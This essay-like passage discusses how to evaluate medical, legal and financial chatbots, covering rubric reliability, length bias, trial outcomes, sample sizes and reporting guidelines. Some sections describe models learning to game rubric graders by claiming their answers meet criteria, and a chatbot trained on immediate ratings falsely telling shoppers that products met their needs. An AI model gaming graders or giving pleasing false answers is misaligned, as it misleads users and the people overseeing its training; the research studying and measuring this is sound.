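A rubric is only as reliable as the judgements behind it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said the criterion was met 77% of the time, so two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), which is not far above the physicians' rate.

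Doctors disagreed most often on whether an answer sought enough context (30.0%) and on emergency referrals (25.8%), two of the most important judgements in triage. Differences between individual doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, so the disagreement didn't come mainly from some being stricter than others. Missing information or ambiguous wording in the case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Fuller cases might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although these factors explained only about 3% of the variation.

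Physicians' frequent disagreement also affects the grading model, GPT-4.1, which agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The legal and financial experts who worked on *PRBench* were more consistent, perhaps because it required criteria that most readers could judge objectively. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, found that difficult cases often involved plausible answers that did not spell out details such as emergency thresholds or follow-up plans.

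### Long answers and learned tricks

Rubrics, like lay preferences, favor longer answers, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion and most criteria award points. *KMed-31B Technical Report* reports that on the hardest HealthBench questions, KMed-31B averaged about 4,100 characters per answer and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,700. The adjustment for length deducts 0.00784 points for each extra character, so the gap of 2,400 characters was worth about 19 points. KMed-31B was ahead before the adjustment, but afterwards it scored 25.25 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 41.21.

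Like Chatbot Arena's style control, the adjustment may remove credit for useful detail. Developers can also tailor answers to it. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system whose developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters after studying how length affected its score on a later version of HealthBench. The instructions said to cut filler but keep drug doses and warning signs. That probably made the answers better for readers too, but the developers chose the length to suit the scoring rule rather than readers.

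During training, models can learn to earn points by claiming that their answers are correct or meet the grading criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined answers that made such claims. The original grader gave them an average score of 0.83. When a model graded them again, with instructions not to give credit for the claims alone, the average fell to 0.42. This drop doesn't measure how inflated rubric scores are in general, because the answers were selected for suspicious wording and a stricter grader may account for part of the difference.

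*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem with a simple sum:

grader's score = true quality + grader's bias + random error

If a grading model favours long, confident or flattering answers, training can raise scores by exploiting that bias while the quality of the answers stays the same or falls. RLHF has the same weakness, except that the biases come from people rather than a grading model.

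Making the rubric's criteria harder to predict is a partial remedy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested randomly removing some criteria at each training step, and removing 30% to 50% worked best. The method raised scores from a separate judge by up to 3% on the hardest HealthBench questions. This gain is small, and the separate judge was also a model.

A rubric score measures only the text of the chatbot's answer, and users in the Oxford trial often left out a correct condition that the chatbot had mentioned when they gave their own answers. A criterion such as "mentions when to seek emergency care" would give full points to an answer that puts the warning after nine other possibilities. The criteria could require answers to put the most urgent action first, but only a test with lay users would show whether that changes what people do.

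### What lay users know that experts don't

Lay preferences also contain information that a doctor's checklist lacks, such as whether the user understood an explanation or found it condescending. A doctor who knows what "haemorrhage" means may not notice that an answer never explained it. OpenAI says users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

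Users also know what they want. One patient with advanced cancer may want every treatment that could add a month of life, while another wants to spend that month at home. A tenant may care more about staying on good terms with the landlord than about recovering the whole deposit. A rubric that awards points for the medically or legally strongest option could train a chatbot to push people towards goals they don't have. Experts can write criteria that reward asking about the user's goals, but they can't decide in advance what those goals should be.

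It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of judgement, but how a developer combines them matters. In the headache example, the plain answer scores 0.72 on the rubric and the pleasant answer scores 0. Suppose users rate the plain answer 0.2 and the pleasant one 1.0. If the developer multiplies the user rating by a weight and adds the result to the rubric score, the pleasant answer gets the higher total whenever the weight is above about 0.9.

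A safer arrangement would count user ratings only for answers that pass the expert criteria on safety. High ratings then couldn't make up for telling someone with a thunderclap headache to stay at home, but users could still choose between a kind and a blunt way of sending the person to hospital. This depends on the grader recognising the unsafe answer, so it still needs good criteria.

### Ratings collected after the consequences

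Another possibility is to keep asking users for their opinion, but later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, a user with a particular requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, chose among three products. The chatbot could see the full list of features, but the user had to ask about them.

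The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings made straight after the chat. They trained another on ratings made after the rater had learned how the purchase turned out, a method they call hindsight simulation. In both cases, a larger language model played the shopper and rated the chatbot.

As the version trained on immediate ratings got higher ratings, its users made worse decisions. In one example, it gave the false answer that two televisions had the required resolution, while the version trained with hindsight answered that none did.

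The researchers then had 200 people use the two versions, 100 each. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return it. The researchers scored each decision as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable choice scored 1.

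| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people rated the two versions almost equally, although one had led to much worse decisions. The difference in decision scores is far too large to be due to chance. This is some of the clearest evidence that approval ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in decision accuracy. The 0.05 difference in the immediate ratings could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the worse version.

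The purchases were imaginary, the chatbot's replies were written in advance, and the ratings used for training came from a model simulating a shopper. The feedback was also unusually clear, because a buyer can find out straight away whether a television has 8K resolution.

Hindsight simulation avoids the long wait for a real outcome by having a language model predict what will happen after the user's decision. The prediction doesn't rely on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve its score by making the user too optimistic. Liang and colleagues argue that this advantage remains even if the predictions are imperfect. But if the model wrongly predicted that every sudden headache was harmless, the chatbot would still be trained to tell people they don't need care.

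Even if an assistant correctly predicts how people will rate its advice once they know the outcome, training it to maximise those ratings might teach it to keep people at home when they should go to hospital. Suppose 10% of people with a sudden, severe headache have a bleed around the brain. If they all stay at home, the 90% without a bleed recover and rate the advice 5 out of 5, and the 10% with one rate it 1, so the average is 4.6. If they all go to hospital, the 90% without a bleed rate the advice 3 because they wasted an evening, and the 10% with one rate it 5, so the average is 3.2.

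Training on these hindsight ratings would favour the dangerous advice, even though every rater knew what had happened. Avoiding this would require weighting a missed bleed far more heavily than a wasted evening, and someone would have to choose the weights.

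## Outcomes that studies could feasibly collect

To weigh a missed bleed against a wasted evening, a developer needs to know how often a chatbot's advice leads to each. Studies can't get those figures from ratings, but they can get them from other measures. Several of these are cheap, though collecting them can take anywhere from minutes to months.

### From a few minutes to several months

The quickest measure is a decision scored against a gold standard, as in the Oxford trial. The Huazhong trial also took all its measurements within one survey session, according to Syfrah. Collecting such data can cost very little. The Berlin trial paid 600 people €0.53 each for about four minutes' work, plus €0.06 for a correct final choice, or at most €354 in total. Older research on symptom checkers often didn't include users. Breda and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which 23 symptom checkers listed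 the correct diagnosis first in only 34% of evaluations.

It helps to ask participants for a decision before they see the advice as well as after. If the share of correct decisions doesn't change, the advice may have had no effect, or it may have corrected 15 people in 100 and misled another 15. Researchers can tell which happened only by comparing each person's two decisions.

Researchers can measure understanding and confidence on the same day. A person whom a chatbot has told to rest at home should be able to say which new symptom would mean going to hospital. For confidence, each person states the probability that their decision is right, and the researcher calculates a Brier score:

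Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong

Studies could ask people how sure they are of their decisions and calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if the decision is correct, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better. Suppose 45% of people decide correctly and everyone is 60% sure. The score is 0.45 × 0.16 + 0.55 × 0.36, or 0.27. If a chatbot makes everyone 90% sure without changing any decisions, the score rises to 0.45, a harm that counting only correct decisions would not detect.

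People can understand advice and still not use it. The Boston Fed's *Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers* describes a tenant facing eviction who had photographs of the problems in her apartment and knew the law that helped her. She used neither in a hallway negotiation before the hearing, and explained that "it didn't come up."

After one to four weeks, researchers can ask what people did and which other sources they checked. The question "Did you see a doctor, and on what date?" is better than "Did you follow the advice?" because people in a control group who never used the chatbot can also answer it.

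The main problem at this stage is that many participants don't answer the follow-up. Suppose 100 people enter a study, 9 answer the follow-up and 6 of those saw a doctor. The true share who saw a doctor could be anywhere from 6% to 97%. If 95 answer and 63 saw a doctor, it must be between 63% and 68%. The Fitbit study and the British trial of personal advice had response rates like these, respectively, although many of the Fitbit users who reported no diagnosis may not have had one to report. Brodeur and colleagues planned to interview patients after their clinic appointments, but so many dropped out that the team began interviewing patients straight after the chat instead, when they couldn't yet say how the chatbot had affected their appointment.

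The best evidence of outcomes months later is in records that hospitals, courts and banks already keep. Researchers can match these records to a study's participants, including those who stop answering surveys. This is called record linkage. In the Boston clinic study, two patients missed their appointments after using AMIE, and their charts showed that both later saw their own doctors and came to no harm.

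Researchers need to plan linkage from the start. The Boston patients gave written consent and a separate authorisation under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, before they used the chatbot. Marecka and colleagues analysed anonymous logs from Infermedica's public website. This let them study 116,890 sessions without contacting anyone, but they couldn't find out whether the people told to call an ambulance had done so.

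### What to measure in each field

The dropout column below gives rough expectations, not measured rates, and consent rules vary by country.

| Field | Measure | Who holds the data | Consent needed | Likely dropout | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Right level of care | Researchers | Ordinary study consent | Low | Nobody is ill if the cases are written |
| Medicine | Time to diagnosis | Doctors, hospitals | Access to medical records | Low, apart from care elsewhere | People who stay away from doctors get no diagnosis |
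| Medicine | Repeat or emergency visits | Hospitals, insurers | Access to medical records | Low, apart from care elsewhere | A visit may be needless or overdue |
| Medicine | Symptom scores | Patients | Ordinary study consent | Moderate to high | Grateful users may report fewer symptoms |
| Law | Response filed on time | Court | Permission to match a chat to a case | Low | Filing a response isn't winning |
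| Law | Default judgment | Court | Permission to match a chat to a case | Low | A bad settlement also avoids a default |
| Law | Sum awarded | Court, or the parties if they settle | As above, plus settlement papers | High for settlements | Stronger claims win more |
| Law | Expert review of documents | User, court | Permission to read documents | Moderate | Polished writing may impress reviewers |
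| Finance | Fees paid | Banks, brokers | Access to account data | Moderate | Accounts elsewhere stay hidden |
| Finance | Diversification | Banks, brokers, pension funds | Access to account data | Moderate | The right mix depends on the person's goals |
| Finance | Missed payments | Lenders, credit agencies | Access to credit records | Low | A lost job can outweigh any advice |

Emergency visits are the hardest of these outcomes to interpret. The number of visits rises whether a chatbot correctly sends people with chest pain to hospital or needlessly sends people with indigestion. Marecka and colleagues cite an Australian health system where a triage tool redirected more than half of the users who had planned to go to an emergency room, and a Portuguese insurer that reported the same for 48%. Those figures are good news only if the redirected people didn't need emergency care. Researchers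 who count visits should therefore also have doctors judge whether each visit was necessary, without knowing which group the patient was in.

Records also contain mistakes. In two cases in the Boston study, the visit reason listed in the patient's chart didn't match what the patient wanted to discuss.

### What legal and financial records have already shown

Legal-aid researchers have used court and agency records for years, and a trial of a legal chatbot could do the same. In debt cases, default judgments, where the court rules for the creditor without hearing the other side, are a particularly useful outcome to track because they are common, serious and easy to count. Temple Law School's *New report identifies practical steps courts can take to reduce default judgments* (2023) says that about half of the cases that third-party debt collectors bring in Philadelphia's municipal court end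 this way.

A letter can change whether people take part in their own lawsuits. In *The Problem of Default, Part I*, Greiner and Matthews (2015) randomly assigned people with debt cases in Boston to receive one of two kinds of mailing or nothing. Both mailings roughly doubled the share who took part. Studies should also record how cases end, because people who take part don't necessarily do better. The Debt Collection Lab, which studies debt lawsuits, evaluated a California law on third-party debt buyers and found no significant effect on the share of people who responded to lawsuits, which stayed at about 8%. But default judgments in debt buyers' cases fell by 7 percentage points relative to cases brought by the original creditors, an effect that a study measuring only responses would have missed.

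Good help can also have drawbacks that its recipients don't notice. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) used a lottery to offer some people appealing decisions about unemployment benefits free representation from a well-respected Harvard student clinic. In state records, the offer had no statistically significant effect on whether people won, but it delayed their cases by about two weeks. Roughly a third of the clinic's clients had been wrongly refused benefits and eventually had the decision reversed, so the delay probably made them wait longer for money they were owed. A client who won could easily have given the clinic top marks without knowing about the delay.

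The trial covered only 207 claims, according to J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*. If the groups were about equal and roughly half the claimants won, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 19 percentage points or more, so it is weak evidence that representation doesn't help. In another randomised study, summarised by LegalAidResearch, tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court did better when offered full representation than when offered limited help. A chatbot is more like limited help than full representation, since the tenant still has to speak in court.

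Financial studies can easily measure the wrong outcome. *Delinquent Debt Repayment*, from the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, describes a trial of a simplified letter to people with overdue debts. The letter raised the share who paid online from 1.49% to 2.16% but had no effect on how many paid at all. Researchers who tracked only online payments would have called the letter a success. A chatbot could likewise persuade people to open a savings account without increasing what they save. The Boston Fed article describes plans for a broader test, in which researchers would give people redesigned self-help materials and then track both their debt cases and their credit scores.

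### How many people a study needs

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

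In the Oxford trial, about 43% of the control group chose the right level of care. To detect a rise to 48%, a researcher needs about 1,550 people per group (7.85 × (0.2451 + 0.2496) / 0.0025). The gap between the rates affects the sample size most because it is squared, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Responses to a lawsuit rise from 8% to 16% | 255 |
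| Wrong decisions to stay at home fall from 20% to 15% | 900 |
| Correct triage rises from 43% to 48% | 1,550 |
| Default judgments fall from 50% to 45% | 1,560 |
| A serious harm falls from 1.0% to 0.7% | 14,700 |

These figures are for people who complete the study. If a fifth drop out, the researcher has to recruit about 1,940 people per group (1,550 / 0.8) for the triage comparison. Recruiting more people restores precision but doesn't correct the bias that arises if those who leave differ from those who stay.

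The last row shows why there is so little evidence about serious harm. Preventing 3 harms in every 1,000 people would be well worthwhile, but detecting that effect takes more than 29,000 participants who really have the problem. A university team would struggle to recruit that many, so the companies that sell the products are best placed to measure rare harms. Infermedica's website, for example, recorded four times that number of sessions in 28 weeks.

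Smaller teams can measure a more common event that comes before the harm, such as a decision to stay at home during a medical emergency. In the example above, this takes about 900 people per group. Some people who make the wrong decision in the study would still avoid harm because a spouse stepped in or because they were lucky, so the result shows a change in risk rather than in harm.

### Inviting people at random

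Researchers can't easily run a year-long trial in which half the participants avoid ChatGPT, because anyone can open it at home and many people already do. They can instead use an encouragement design, in which they randomly choose who is encouraged to use a chatbot, for example with a free subscription or a short lesson. All participants remain free to use it or not.

The researchers then compare everyone they invited, including people who never opened the chatbot, with everyone they didn't invite. People who choose to use a chatbot differ from people who don't, so comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem the invitation was meant to solve. Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of studies that compared people who had lawyers with people who didn't, and found only two credible, both randomised.

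Suppose 70% of invited people use the chatbot, compared with 30% of the others, and 45% of the invited group make the right decision, compared with 43%. The invitation improved decisions by 2 points. Since it changed what only 40% of people used, the effect on those people was larger:

effect of use = (45% − 43%) / (70% − 30%) = 2 points / 0.4 = 5 points

This 5-point figure is the average effect on people who used the chatbot because of the invitation. The design does not estimate the effect on the 30% who ignored the invitation or the 30% who would have used the chatbot anyway, although a developer may most want to know about regular users.

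The calculation also assumes that the invitation affects people only by getting them to use the chatbot. An email headed "Worried about a symptom?" might send some people straight to a doctor, and the formula would wrongly count that as an effect of the chatbot. The formula also assumes that the invitation doesn't put off anyone who would otherwise have used the chatbot. Estimating the 2-point effect of the invitation itself requires neither assumption, and that estimate may be more useful to a health service deciding whether to promote a chatbot.

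This design needs a much larger sample. When the invitation changes use by 40 points, a 5-point effect shrinks to 2 points across the whole group, so the required sample is about 1 / 0.4², or 6.25, times as large. The triage comparison then needs about 9,700 people per group instead of 1,550, and the rare-harm comparison needs roughly 100,000.

Even a 40-point increase in use is optimistic, because only 35% of the people who enrolled in the Fitbit study completed a conversation, although all of them had agreed to take part. If an invitation raises use by only 20 points, the required sample grows 25-fold, to nearly 39,000 per group. The benefits trial had a similar difficulty, because some people offered a student lawyer declined and some who weren't offered one found help elsewhere. Greiner and Pattanayak could not reach a firm conclusion about whether using a lawyer affected the chance of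 winning.

An encouragement design therefore suits a large organisation, such as an insurer, a court or a bank, that can send invitations cheaply and already holds the records. A small team would do better to assign people directly to a chatbot or a search engine for a single session.

### Bad advice, emergencies and fair lotteries

Researchers shouldn't knowingly give bad advice to people with real problems. They can use written cases to test how people respond to errors, then correct every error before the session ends. With real patients, they can compare two versions of a chatbot that both seem safe, or add a chatbot to the patients' usual care.

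A lottery is easiest to defend when it takes nothing away from anyone. Greiner and Pattanayak looked for legal services that had more eligible clients than they could help, so some people would have gone without help even if there had been no study. In *Targeted Debt Relief*, Dobbie and Song (2019) studied people with credit-card debts, who were offered either the standard repayment programme, as the control group, or a more generous one. A bank could test a chatbot the same way by offering it to some customers, chosen by lottery, in addition to its ordinary advice line.

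Studies of real illness also need a rule for when to intervene. In the Boston clinic study, physicians watched each chat and had instructions to stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed by the AI, might come to clinical harm or asked to stop. The team also paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the data.

Physicians can watch 100 chats this way, but not 29,000. A larger study could show every participant a fixed list of danger signs at the start, use software to flag worrying messages, and have a clinician on call. The software will miss some emergencies, so the researchers should first test it on written cases and report how many it missed.

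The rules for when clinicians step in to protect patients also affect a study's results. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone to stay at home and a clinician phones to correct the advice, the patient goes to hospital and the records show no harm. Closer supervision therefore makes a chatbot look safer, so researchers should count every such intervention as a separate outcome and have independent doctors judge whether the chatbot's advice was dangerous.

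### When the model changes halfway through

The model behind a chatbot may change during a study that takes months. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* warns that the same product name can refer to different underlying models over time. In the Boston study, the researchers themselves switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because responses were slow. They expected only a minimal loss of performance, but comparing results from before and after the switch couldn't have confirmed this. With about 50 patients on each model, accuracy would have to fall from 75% to about 49% before the study could reliably detect the drop.

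Researchers can prevent the model from changing during a study by using a fixed version, as the Fitbit study did, but few people may still use that version by the time the results are published. Testing the public product is more realistic but makes it less clear which version the results apply to. A sensible compromise is to use the public product, record the date and model version of every conversation, and keep assigning people to both groups throughout the study, so that each version has a control group from the same weeks. If all the chatbot sessions took place in spring and all the control sessions in autumn, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effects of the flu season.

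### What reporting guidelines cover

*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) found 137 studies of chatbot health advice from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% reported key details such as when the questions were asked or the number of chat sessions or prompts, and most didn't give enough information to identify the model.

Their guideline, CHART, is a checklist of 12 items with 39 parts. Researchers should give the model's name, version and release date, the exact prompts, and the date and place of each query. They should also publish all the chatbot's answers, define the gold standard, say whether the graders knew which chatbot they were grading, and report harmful or misleading answers. These details would have helped in the dispute over ChatGPT Health, which was about how the prompts were worded and how the replies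 were graded.

But a study can follow the whole checklist without involving any lay users. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* followed CHART and enrolled no patients, and it rightly cautions readers not to treat its findings as evidence of patient outcomes. Huo and colleagues say that CHART doesn't apply to randomised trials or to studies that follow patients over time. They recommend using it alongside CONSORT, the standard guideline for trials, or STROBE, for observational studies, until they publish extensions for these designs.

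The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 Statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) asks researchers to report how many people in each group received the intended treatment, how many left and why, and how the treatment was delivered in practice. For a chatbot trial, that includes how many people opened the chatbot, how long they used it and which model answered them. CONSORT-AI extends the guideline to trials of AI systems, and SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols that researchers write before those trials. *Conversational Agents to Support Pain Management* recommends using such guidelines because most of the studies it reviewed didn't properly describe the software they tested.

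None of these guidelines can make up for outcomes a study didn't measure. CHART doesn't ask for both a user's rating and the same user's decision, so researchers have to choose to collect both.

### A minimum set for a modest study

A small team could randomly assign 3,100 people to a chatbot or to their usual sources. Each person would decide on one written case, then use the same kind of help for a real, non-urgent question of their own. At the £2.25 per person that the Oxford trial paid, this would cost about £7,000, plus the recruitment platform's fees and a small payment for answering a follow-up survey. The team would collect:

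- a decision on the written case before and after using the source, with the person's confidence each time
- a rating of the source from 1 to 7, straight after the second decision
- an answer to one question about what would make the problem urgent
- the full conversation or search history, with the date and model version
- two weeks later, what the person did about their own question, what else they checked and a second rating of the source
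- optional consent to look up medical, court or account records later

People in the control group would rate their own sources, so the team could see whether the chatbot raised ratings, improved decisions or did both. The team should also compare each person's rating with the quality of their decisions.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,550 chatbot users rate it 6 or 7, and 46% of them choose the right level of care. Of the 550 who rate it lower, 45% choose correctly. The margin of error on this difference is about 5 percentage points, so at best, users who gave high ratings would be slightly more likely to choose correctly. The developer would then have little reason to treat high ratings as evidence that its medical advice was working.
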